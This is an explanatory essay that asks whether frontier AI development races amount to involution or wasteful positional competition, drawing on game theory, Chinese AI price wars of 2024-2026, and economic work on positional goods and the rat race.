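# AI development races as involution and wasteful positional competition

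## The claim about AI races and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI development race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable AI systems than their rivals, and sooner. The competitors, called frontier developers, are companies and state projects whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some critics say this competition has become involution (*neijuan* in Chinese), in which participants put in ever more effort while the collective benefit stagnates or falls. They argue that each developer spends more mainly to keep its place, that society gains little from the extra spending, and that developers sacrifice safety work for speed. Others see the race as ordinary but very expensive competition. A third possibility is that the race produces useful systems but developers take harmful risks to build them.

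### Who is racing, and for what

Observers disagree about which companies lead the AI race. In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) writes that three American companies, Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), dominated frontier models until recently. Pejic thinks the contest has since narrowed to Anthropic and Google. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, published eight days earlier, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders. In mid-2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Meta to overtake Google within six months, according to Bu Shuqing in *SemiAnalysis: Meta AI Could Overtake Google Within Half a Year*.

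SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, is behind these four, as are Microsoft and Amazon, which rely heavily on other companies' models. Chinese developers compete mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

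The most visible prize is customers. According to Pejic, Anthropic takes 55% of what businesses spend on direct programming access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share, while ChatGPT still leads among consumers. Companies also compete for investment. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock market debut in November 2026. Months earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) had explained that the first company to reach public investors would have an advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. Talent is scarce enough that Meta put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI and used the deal to hire researchers away from OpenAI and Anthropic. These prizes reinforce one another, since capital buys computing power, which helps to build better models, which attract customers and more capital.

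Governments want a different prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists possible rewards for the country that first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI): influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The most extreme reward would be a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces this idea through American policy, including a federal AI plan of July 2025 with "Winning the Race" in its title.

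Most of the money goes into data centers and the chips inside them. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, puts the expected capital spending of five large American technology companies at about $700 billion for 2026. Companies also compete through their employees' working hours. Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks and called this necessary to win the race to AGI.

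The AI race may not have a clear finish line. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, names several candidates, including AGI, the best models and the best test scores. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race must have a defined end state, and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead. Even a small lead could justify enormous spending if there is a finish line and the winner takes everything, but in a perpetual race the same lead may be worth only a few months of extra sales.

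### The claim in five premises

The charge of involution bundles several claims together, and someone can accept some of them and reject others. Spelled out, they are:

1. **Rank:** the rewards of frontier AI depend mainly on a developer's position relative to its rivals.
2. **Matching:** rivals match one another's effort, so the total effort rises.
3. **Waste:** the added effort yields society less than it costs.
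4. **Safety:** developers give up safety work for speed.
5. **Limit:** a limit binding everyone would leave the competitors, or society, better off.

The premises of rank and matching together describe a rat race, in which everyone works harder than they would all prefer because rewards depend on relative standing. The work itself may or may not be useful. Judging the other three premises requires some ideas from economics and game theory.

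### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that produced it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the car's buyer. A company tends to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because it does not bear the full cost of that harm. Liability law and regulation exist partly to make the company bear that cost.

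This repair stops working for very large harms, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's own prospectus warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, West (2026) described a race to the bottom in which the American public absorbs all the downside risks.

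Externalities can also be beneficial. Economists call it a spillover when one developer's research helps a rival, a hospital or a university that did not pay for it. Competition for rank also creates a positional externality, which is the loss that one competitor imposes on others by raising its own relative standing.

### Why everyone might race when nobody wants to

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Such an outcome is stable but not necessarily good. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a stable outcome that all the players dislike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply it to AI with the payoffs below, where a higher number is better for the player who receives it.

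| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. Abraham and colleagues describe the same trap for the United States and China: neither can change course alone without losing out, but both would gain by changing together.

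Financial writers also apply the model to company budgets. In *From "Prisoner's Dilemma" to "Reflexivity"*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Long Yue reports an investment firm's argument that heavy AI spending is the rational strategy for each technology giant, whatever its competitors do.

Developers can end up in a race without being greedy. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A developer with that aim might still race if it thought a rival's victory would be worse for humanity. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both made similar arguments about competition between democratic and authoritarian countries.

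But the payoffs are assumptions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the table in order to reject it. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner and makes the opponent more likely to race. Suppose the added risk cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. A player who expects its rival to hold back now does best by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5, but a player who expects its rival to race still does best by racing. The game then has two equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back, and the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore involves a judgment about how dangerous racing is for the winner.

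### Transfers and waste

The table also counts only the players, and what is bad for them can be good for customers, workers or bystanders. In a price war, for example, each seller would prefer that all of them kept prices high, but each cuts anyway, and consumers mostly benefit, as Askell and colleagues note. If a developer lowers a subscription from $20 to $15, the customer gains the $5 that the developer loses. Such a transfer moves value from one party to another without destroying it.

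A race is wasteful when it uses up labor, electricity or machinery that would have done more good elsewhere. If two companies each train a model and the second offers nothing that the first did not, the resources used to train the second are wasted. The money spent on wages and chips is still a transfer, because somebody received it, but society loses whatever those engineers and chips would otherwise have produced.

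This distinction helps in judging much of the commentary on AI spending. Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*, argues that the spending is pushing up prices well beyond Silicon Valley. Higher prices hurt buyers but also raise sellers' incomes, so to find the waste one has to ask what else the chips and power would have been used for.

Investors' losses also need careful interpretation. In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, companies put more than $500 billion into fiber-optic cable and wireless networks. By 2002, more than 23 major telecom firms had filed for bankruptcy, and less than 5% of the fiber was in use. Long recounts this as a warning to shareholders, but adds that the cheap bandwidth left behind helped Netflix, YouTube and cloud computing grow. The shareholders lost their money, but much of its value seems to have gone to other people.

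### A race can be wasteful, dangerous, both or neither

The waste premise and the safety premise are independent. A race would be productive but dangerous if developers cut their testing short and used the rushed models to find new medicines worth far more than the spending. It would be safe but wasteful if they tested everything thoroughly and spent hundreds of billions on nearly identical models. Evidence that AI is useful therefore does not refute the charge about safety, and a careful safety record would not show that the money was well spent.

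For some purposes, it is right to count the expected damage from accidents among a race's losses. But this makes any sufficiently dangerous race "wasteful" by definition, so it helps to assess waste and safety separately, with resources and ordinary benefits under waste and the risk of serious harm under safety.

Likewise, waste and danger may need different remedies. A spending cap might save money without making testing more thorough, while a common testing standard might reduce the danger without reducing spending. Askell and colleagues make the related point that companies can agree not to compete on safety investment and still compete on research.

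### What would count against each premise

Rank matters little if followers do nearly as well as leaders, which is possible because followers can use the leader's research and wait until the market and regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these late-mover advantages may outweigh the advantages of being first, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Large, lasting profits for developers in third or fifth place would be evidence against the premise that rank matters, as would leads that disappear before they become profitable. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting". Cheap open-weight models could make rank worthless by turning all models into a commodity, or make it matter more by eliminating profits everywhere except at the very top.

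Spending that rises everywhere at once could mean that developers are matching each other or that customers want more AI from every supplier. A better test is whether a developer can hold its effort steady while a rival raises its own, without suffering for it. Siegler thought in August 2026 that the frontier was "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. A long pause would have been evidence against the premise, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. The stated intentions of at least one developer fit the premise better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as saying that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that improves AI.

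The waste premise concerns the added effort, not AI as a whole. AI could be enormously valuable even if the last $100 billion only brought results a few months sooner. Refuting the premise requires showing that the extra spending benefits users, science and other industries by more than it costs. Revenue is a poor measure of that benefit because it leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, as well as harm to third parties. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that spending far exceeds revenue, which is bad news for investors but doesn't show that the extra spending is wasteful.

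Racing can lead developers to sacrifice safety for speed only if safety work slows them down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that it does, stating that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. Advocates of racing reply that research on making AI systems act as intended may itself depend on having more capable systems to study. Behavior under pressure is more direct evidence. In the simplified race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Real developers who fell behind and kept their testing intact would be evidence against the claim that racing weakens safety. The claim should be judged by the safety margin, meaning the testing, safeguards, research and time that a developer keeps between a system's capability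 and the point at which it could cause serious harm. Budgets alone would not settle the question, because a company can spend more on safety every year and still see that margin shrink if capability grows faster.

A limit fails if developers shift their effort to something it does not cover, or if a developer not bound by it overtakes those who are. A limit can also help developers but harm society, as it would if a cap raised their profits and made customers wait longer for better models without improving safety. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, so the claim that a limit benefits developers and the claim that it benefits society need separate evidence.

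## Involution, from rice farming to Chinese AI price wars

Anthropologists wrote about involution long before anyone applied the word to technology companies. Scholars have since used it for three different things: growing intricacy within a fixed form, falling returns to extra work, and competition that leaves the competitors as a group no better off. The AI race could show any one of these without the other two.

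### Carvings and rice fields

In 1936 the American anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser used "involution" to describe cultures that settle on a pattern and then keep elaborating it instead of replacing it. His examples included Maori carving and Gothic architecture. Tang's *Involution in China* quotes his description of the result as "progressive complication, a variety within uniformity, virtuosity within monotony". This kind of involution doesn't require rivals or imply any loss. A carver who adds finer detail to a familiar pattern may well produce a more valuable carving.

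Clifford Geertz applied the idea to economic life in 1963 with *Agricultural Involution*, a book about rice farming on Java. The island's population was growing, and its Dutch rulers wanted crops for export. Farmers had little capital or spare land, so they put more and more labor into the irrigated rice fields they already had. In McCullough's (2019) summary of the argument, output per hectare rose but income per person did not.

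Specialists on Java have strongly criticized the book. *Rice, sugar, and livestock in Java, 1820-1940* (2015) credits Geertz with showing how much labor wet-rice farming can absorb as a population grows, but faults him for neglecting the archives. White's *'Agricultural involution' and its critics* (1983) devotes 42 pages to the objections. Critics often dispute Geertz's picture of villagers sharing work and poverty fairly evenly. Many Javanese villagers owned no land and worked for neighbors who did, so stagnant income per head could hide gains for some and losses for others.

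### More cloth, less pay per day

The historian Philip Huang applied the idea to China and gave it a more exact economic meaning. In *Revisiting "the Great Divergence"* (Huang, 2023), he defines involution as growth in output per unit of land but not per laborer. His main example is the spread of cotton in the Yangzi delta, where a typical farm had only one or two acres.

Growing cotton on one *mu* of land (about a sixth of an acre), then spinning and weaving it, took 160 to 180 days of work. A mu of rice took 10 days. The cotton brought in three to four times as much as the rice, for roughly eighteen times the labor. Families accepted this because land was scarce and because women, children and the elderly could do much of the work at little or no cost. Cotton then pushed up the price of land until rice growers could not compete. Farms that hired workers disappeared too, because they had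 to pay wages and family farms did not.

Taken at face value, these figures imply that a day of cotton work returned about a fifth as much as a day of rice work. But Huang's estimates vary. In *Communications to the editor*, replying to the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, he puts the return on spinning at a third to a half of that on farming, and calls spinning the worst-paid step in making cloth.

*"Involution" or Seasonality* (Ma and Peng, 2021) offers a different explanation for the low returns. China's monsoon climate concentrated farm work in short periods. In the north, farmers had 15 to 20 days to harvest winter wheat, and households needed enough workers to finish in time. Those same people had almost no field work for much of the winter. Spinning paid poorly compared with harvesting, but it was much better than earning nothing. Ma and Peng conclude that such side-work helped the rural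 economy support more people and more trade, although it did not bring modern growth, which came from industry and wider markets outside farming.

Their objection applies well beyond cotton. A falling return per hour is a sign of waste only if the extra hours had a better use, and Chinese farmers often had nothing better to do in January. AI researchers and advanced chips usually have several better uses, so the objection is a weaker defense of an AI race than of winter spinning.

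### Competition without an exit

Accounts differ on how the word reached Chinese. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) credits the translators of a book by Prasenjit Duara, a historian who wrote about involution in local government, with combining the characters for "inner" and "to roll" into *neijuan*. Luo, writing in the *Beijing News*, traces the word to the reception of Huang's work in the 1980s and argues that Chinese readers misunderstood the concept from the start, although their version turned out to describe a surprising range of things.

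In 2020 *neijuan* became a popular word for exhausting competition at school and work. The anthropologist Xiang Biao gave the best-known explanation of this usage in an interview with The Paper (2020), a Chinese news site. He compared people caught in involution to a spinning top that has to keep whipping itself to stay upright. He blamed a highly integrated competition with no way out, in which everyone pursues the same few rewards. Luo gives the example of employers who raise their degree requirements and set obscure tests simply to eliminate applicants, who then study harder for the same number of jobs.

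Xu Yingjin (2021), a philosopher at Fudan University, objects to stretching a farming term this far. He argues that markets helped end involution in agriculture but produce much of what people now call involution. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because farmers stuck with low returns need better tools or other jobs, while applicants competing for a fixed number of posts would gain nothing from better study tools if everyone got them.

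Three invented cases show how the meanings come apart. In each, the people involved double their hours.

| Case | Hours | Total result | Result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carver adds detail to an old pattern | 10 → 20 | 100 → 250 yuan | 10 → 12.5 yuan |
| A lone farmer weeds the same field again | 10 → 20 | 100 → 160 kg of rice | 10 → 8 kg |
| Five shops advertise to the same 100 customers | 50 → 100 | 100 → 100 customers | 2 → 1 |

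The carving becomes more intricate, and the carver's time becomes more valuable. The farmer gets less for each hour but still grows 60% more rice, and has no competitor. The shops gain nothing as a group, but each has good reason to advertise more, because a shop that doubled its hours alone would draw 33 customers instead of 20. Diminishing returns in AI, such as ever larger training runs for smaller improvements, would put developers in the farmer's position, where extra work still produces something. The claim that their race is futile holds only if, like the shops, they gain nothing as a group.

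### Involution games

Since 2021 several researchers have built mathematical models of the shops' problem. *Involution game with spatio-temporal heterogeneity of social resources* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2022) places 160,000 simulated players on a square grid. Each player chooses low or high effort and competes in groups of five, made up of a player and its four nearest neighbors. Each group divides a fixed resource among its members in proportion to their effort, and an amount for that effort is then deducted from each member's share.

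Suppose the resource is worth 20, low effort costs 1 and high effort costs 2, and a unit of effort counts the same whoever makes it. The payoffs are then as follows.

| Players choosing high effort | Payoff to each low-effort player | Payoff to each high-effort player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| One | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Four | 1.22 | 2.44 |
| All five | – | 2 |

In this five-player prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by choosing high effort, whatever the others do, but when everyone chooses it they all get 2 instead of 3.

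The simulated players do not work any of this out. From time to time one of them compares its payoff with a neighbor's and is more likely to copy the neighbor if the neighbor is doing better. In a large population where players meet at random, high effort starts to spread when the extra share it wins is worth more than its extra cost:

(βd / [(n − 1)c + βd] − 1/n) × M > d − c

Here M is the resource, n is the size of the group, c and d are the amounts invested in low and high effort, and β is the effectiveness of each unit invested in high effort. With the numbers above, high effort spreads once M exceeds 7.5. Both strategies survive between 7.5 and 11.25, and above 11.25 high effort can take over completely. On the grid, Wang and Szolnoki find that high effort can also disappear again if d becomes too large.

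A larger prize therefore tends to produce more involution. Li, Ge and Shi (2026), in *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources*, reach the same conclusion in a version where players can move between richer and poorer regions, as food delivery riders do. They also find less involution when regions are similarly rich, holding total resources constant. But in these models, involution is measured by the share of players choosing high effort, not by the size of the loss. If the resource in the example rises from 20 to 100, the group still loses only 5 in total when everyone chooses high effort, and each player ends up with 18 instead of 19.

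In these models the resource stays the same size however hard the players work, so all extra effort is wasted by assumption, and the models cannot show that any real competition is futile. Suppose instead that each player who switches to high effort adds 3 to the resource. When all five switch, the resource grows from 20 to 35 and each player nets 5, up from the 3 they got by holding back. In general, universal high effort leaves this group better off whenever each player's extra unit of effort adds more to the resource than the 1 it subtracts from their payoff. Whether AI developers are in an involution game depends on how much their effort adds to what they are competing for, and answering that requires evidence about AI.

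Players may also have more choices than working harder or holding back. *Involution game with strategy of specialization* (Li, 2023) lets them concentrate their effort on one half of the resource instead of spreading it over both. When the two strategies take the same effort, almost all players specialize, except where effort has very little influence on how the resource is divided.

### The price war in Chinese AI

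China's AI market is a good test case for the concept, since people there use the word *neijuan* to describe it. The price war began on May 6, 2024, when DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens. Developers bill customers by the token, which is a fragment of text. Larger rivals responded within about two weeks.

| Date in May 2024 | Company | Price per million input tokens |
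|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | V2 launched at 1 yuan |
| 11 | Zhipu | GLM-3 Turbo cut from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao Pro launched at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 | Baidu | ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite made free |
| 22 | Tencent | Hunyuan Lite made free |

The quick response fits the premise that rivals match one another. But the cuts were less sweeping than they looked, because the free models were small and Baidu kept charging for its flagship.

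DeepSeek had a technical reason for its low price. V2 needed 93% less memory than the company's previous large model to keep track of a text while generating a reply, so one machine could serve many more users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company had priced V2 slightly above cost and had not expected to start a price war. He believed that the big companies had much higher costs and were losing money to match him. Liang was talking about his competitors, so this is weak evidence about their accounts, but it suggests that DeepSeek cut prices by lowering its costs, while the big companies did so by accepting losses.

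Alibaba's price cut from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens transfers money from the company to customers who already used its model. The lower price also makes new uses worthwhile, and society gains from those worth more than they cost to serve. Other new uses are wasteful, but only if the price is below the cost of serving them. If serving a million tokens costs 2 yuan, for example, a customer might pay 0.5 yuan to run a million-token task worth only 0.6 yuan to them, which wastes 1.4 yuan of electricity and computing.

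In early 2026 the contest shifted toward giving people money to try AI apps. Around the Lunar New Year, Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan in giveaways to promote its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion yuan for Yuanbao and Baidu 500 million yuan for its assistant. Much of this was again a transfer to users, but if the three campaigns mostly moved the same people between apps, the effort of running them resembles the shops' advertising. Not all prices fell. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscriptions by at least 30% that February, which would be hard if competition had made its models interchangeable with its rivals'.

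### Too many models?

Duplicated development is a more plausible source of waste than low prices. The Chinese press called the rush to build models the "war of a hundred models". By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 generative AI services with China's internet regulator, up from 117 in March. This count overstates the duplication, since many of the services adapt a model that someone else trained. Still, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2024 that the rush had wasted a great deal of computing power, though it had also given China the ability to catch up with the world's best models. Baidu was an early entrant and would have benefited from fewer competitors, but Li could be right on both points, since most of the models may have been redundant even though the competition taught engineers a lot.

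Companies also bid for the same people. Chinese media reported in late 2024 that Xiaomi had offered a DeepSeek researcher about 10 million yuan a year. Such bidding becomes wasteful if people spend their time changing employers and repeating work they did elsewhere.

Local governments add to the duplication because each wants its own AI industry. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power in July 2025, and other cities run similar schemes. That same month, Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. *MIT Technology Review* had reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. That estimate is rough and secondhand, and the idle capacity may be used later, but an unused data center is much closer to pure waste than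 a model sold too cheaply. Subsidies for having an AI industry encourage cities to build one whether or not it has customers.

### The state's campaign against involution

China's leaders began warning against "involution-style" competition in July 2024. They were worried about much more than AI. Makers of solar panels, batteries and cars were cutting prices while factories stood partly idle, and falling prices were hurting profits across the economy.

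The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 15, 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. Fines go up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000), a small sum for a company that spends billions on discounts. The provision protects a restaurant whose delivery app forces it to offer cheap meals, but it does not directly stop Alibaba from selling its own AI models cheaply. China's older Price Law does prohibit selling below cost to drive out competitors, but cost is hard to define in AI. Training a model takes a huge outlay before the first sale, while answering one more question costs very little, so a price can cover the cost of the answer and still never repay the training.

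The market regulator has also summoned companies. On July 18, 2025, it told the delivery companies Meituan, JD.com and Ele.me to compete rationally. In February 2026, during the New Year giveaways, it summoned a larger group that included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu and again warned against involution-style competition.

The campaign's measured effects are modest. Regulators told Meituan to compete less aggressively in the July to September quarter of 2025, but the discounts continued, and because of them it reported an adjusted loss of about 16 billion yuan for that quarter. Across industry, the prices factories charge were 3.6% lower in July 2025 than a year before, and by December the annual fall had shrunk to 1.9%. The campaign may have helped, but raw material prices also recovered, and comparison with the already low prices of late 2024 made the decline look smaller.

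A campaign against low prices can also end up protecting sellers. As part of the effort against involution, producers of polysilicon, the raw material of solar panels, discussed cutting capacity together. In January 2026 the market regulator warned them not to agree on output or prices, which for buyers would have amounted to a cartel.

### What buyers and survivors gained

Defenders of the AI price war can point to the growth in use. ByteDance says its Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and 16.4 trillion a day a year later, about 137 times as many. Token counts exaggerate the benefit, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer and some of the traffic comes from ByteDance's own apps. Even so, growth on this scale makes the price war very different from an involution game, in which the resource never grows. Chinese developers were competing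 partly for new customers, who got something they had not had before.

Some developers have also left the race, whereas Xiang describes involution as having no exit. 01.AI, a startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models and turned to business applications. Baichuan, another well-funded developer, concentrated on medicine. Both moves look like the specialization in Li's model.

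The developers that stayed in the race became efficient, partly out of necessity. DeepSeek's memory savings were useful well beyond the price war because the company published its methods and released the model for anyone to download. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which now compete with Anthropic for coding work, also came out of this market. Domestic competition may have contributed to these results, as it probably did to China's success in solar panels and electric cars. Its effect is difficult to estimate because Chinese developers also had strong engineers, state support and a shortage of advanced chips that gave them another reason to be efficient.

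Success abroad has not brought profits. In 2024 Zhipu had revenue of 312 million yuan and lost almost 3 billion. It spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development alone, seven times its revenue, so even much higher prices would not have covered its costs.

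## Positional goods and the rat race

Economists in Britain and America were studying this kind of competition long before Chinese students and office workers began to call it *neijuan*. Two works from 1976 shaped the subject. In *Social Limits to Growth*, the British economist Fred Hirsch argued that people increasingly compete for things that a growing economy cannot produce more of. In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales*, the American economist George Akerlof built a model in which people work too hard even though none of them cares about status.

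### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Hirsch divided the economy into a material economy, of things that become easier to produce as technology improves, such as food and clothing, and a positional economy, of things whose supply barely grows. Because Hirsch never defined a positional good in a single sentence, *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from his book: a scarce good whose supply can increase little or not at all in the short or medium term without a loss of quality. Old Master paintings, land by the sea and senior jobs are examples. They are positional because who gets them depends on people's rank in something else, usually income or education.

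Some of these limits are physical, since Rembrandt cannot paint any more pictures. Others are social. A status symbol stops conferring status once everyone owns one, and an undiscovered beach loses some of its appeal once enough tourists find it, even if the sand and water are unchanged.

Growth raises incomes without adding to the supply of positional goods. If ten families want the only two houses on a lake and all their incomes double, the same two families will probably get the houses and pay more for them. The higher price is a transfer to whoever sells. Waste occurs when people give up evenings and weekends to climb the income ranking, because they cannot all move up.

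Where nothing restricts access to a positional good, people crowd in. Families move to a suburb to be near the countryside, and then a newer suburb goes up between them and the fields. The path to senior jobs gets longer, as it does when Chinese employers raise their degree requirements. If ten people apply for three good jobs and each studies for another year, they add ten years of study in total, but there are still only three jobs. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, takes its title from his image of a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

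Hirsch expected the problem to get worse as countries grew richer, because people who have enough food and clothing turn to goods like these. That prediction is shakier than the rest of his argument. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, finds no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies, because the price of status changes too and may put people off buying more of it.

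### Frank's positional externality

The American economist Robert Frank borrowed Hirsch's term but changed its meaning, calling a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), he gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive tailored suits. Every other candidate then looks a little worse by comparison, and this loss is the positional externality.

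A stretch of seashore is positional in Hirsch's sense because nobody can make more of it, even if its owner never compares it with anyone else's. Ordinary houses are positional in Frank's sense because their value depends on how they compare with other people's houses, even though builders can always put up more. Tyssedal notes that first place in any ranking fits both definitions, since there can only be one. People who stopped caring about status might lose interest in luxury watches, but they would still compete for the seashore.

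In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank uses two imaginary choices to argue that comparison with others is important. In the first, you can have a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. In the second, you can have four weeks of vacation while others get six, or two weeks while others get one. Here most people take the four weeks. Frank concludes that housing is more positional than vacation time, and that people therefore work too much to buy houses that are too big.

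Frank also notes that the median newly built American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predicted. He argues that the rich built bigger houses, which changed what the people just below them considered acceptable, and so on down the income scale. The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it, since cheaper credit or changing tastes could also have contributed.

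### How positional is a good?

Most goods are partly positional. Education is a good example. In the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, Hirsch's son Donald writes that schooling helps some people get ahead of others, but also makes a whole workforce more productive. A simple formula can express the mixture:

value to you = your amount − p × the average amount that others have

The positional share, p, runs from 0, where you care only about what you have, to 1, where you care only about the gap between you and everyone else.

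By this formula, someone prefers the smaller house if p is above 0.25 and the longer vacation if p is below 0.4. A person with a p of 0.3 for both would therefore give both of the popular answers to Frank's questions, so the answers alone do not show that housing is more positional than vacations. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* lists four articles that provide better evidence by measuring positionality. In it, the economist Robin Hanson retracts an earlier complaint that Frank had no data. One of the articles, based on a random sample of Swedes, found that income and cars were highly positional on average but leisure and car safety were not.

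The formula also shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a loss. Suppose an extra room is worth $100 a month to a family if no other family adds one, and paying for it means giving up free time worth $90. The positional share is 0.25 for housing and zero for free time.

| | Gain or loss to your family |
|---|---|
| You build and nobody else does | +$10 |
| Everyone builds | −$15 |
| Everyone else builds and you do not | −$25 |

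This is another prisoner's dilemma. Every family builds, and they all lose $15. Frank calls the loss preventable because the families could avoid it by agreeing not to build.

The loss arises because housing is more positional than free time. If the two were equally positional, the general loss of free time would hurt each family less, because everyone else would have less of it too. The lost time would then cost each family $67.50 instead of $90, and each would come out $7.50 ahead. Frank makes the same point about armies, arguing that countries overspend on weapons because falling behind a rival in arms is worse than falling behind in living standards. *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2021) also identifies conditions under which a concern for rank causes no inefficiency, using a more elaborate model of a growing economy.

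### Akerlof's assembly line

Nobody in Akerlof's rat race has to care about rank. The trouble comes from missing information.

In a hypothetical factory, some workers are more able than others. Employers cannot see ability, but they can see how fast each assembly line runs. Workers on a line share what it produces, so everyone wants able colleagues. Faster lines produce more but are more tiring, especially for the less able.

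The numbers below are invented for illustration. At line speed *s*, an able worker produces $20 + $4*s* an hour and a less able worker produces $4 + $4*s*. The strain of the work, in dollars, is *s*²/2 for the able worker and *s*² for the less able one.

| | Line speed | Hourly pay | Strain | Pay minus strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able worker on the slow line | 2 | $12 | $4 | $8 |
| Able worker, if employers could see ability | 4 | $36 | $8 | $28 |
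| Less able worker who joins that line | 4 | $36 | $16 | $20 |
| Able worker, when ability is hidden | 6 | $44 | $18 | $26 |
| Less able worker who joins that line | 6 | $44 | $36 | $8 |

If employers could see ability, able workers would choose speed 4, which suits them best, and less able workers would choose speed 2. When ability is hidden, a less able worker can join the line at speed 4 and end up with $20 instead of $8. Many would, lowering that line's average output and therefore its pay. Able workers can separate themselves by moving to a faster line. Speed 5 is not fast enough, because a less able worker would still end up with $15 there. At speed 6, a less able worker would get only $8, the same as at speed 2, and so has no reason to move.

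The able workers therefore settle at speed 6. Each produces $8 an hour more than at speed 4 but bears $10 more in strain, so each is $2 worse off. None of them can avoid this loss by slowing down alone, because employers would assume that anyone on a slower line was less able. The less able workers work at speed 2, as they would have anyway, so only the able workers overwork.

The outcome also depends on the mix of workers. If more than seven in eight were able, the able workers would do better to stay at speed 4 and accept slightly lower pay.

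### Why associates bill so many hours

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied this idea to large law firms, using data from two of them. Junior lawyers, or associates, spend several years on probation before the firm either makes them partners or requires them to leave. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants colleagues who will keep working hard after promotion. They cannot observe that willingness directly, so they look at the hours an associate bills to clients. Associates respond by billing more hours than they otherwise would.

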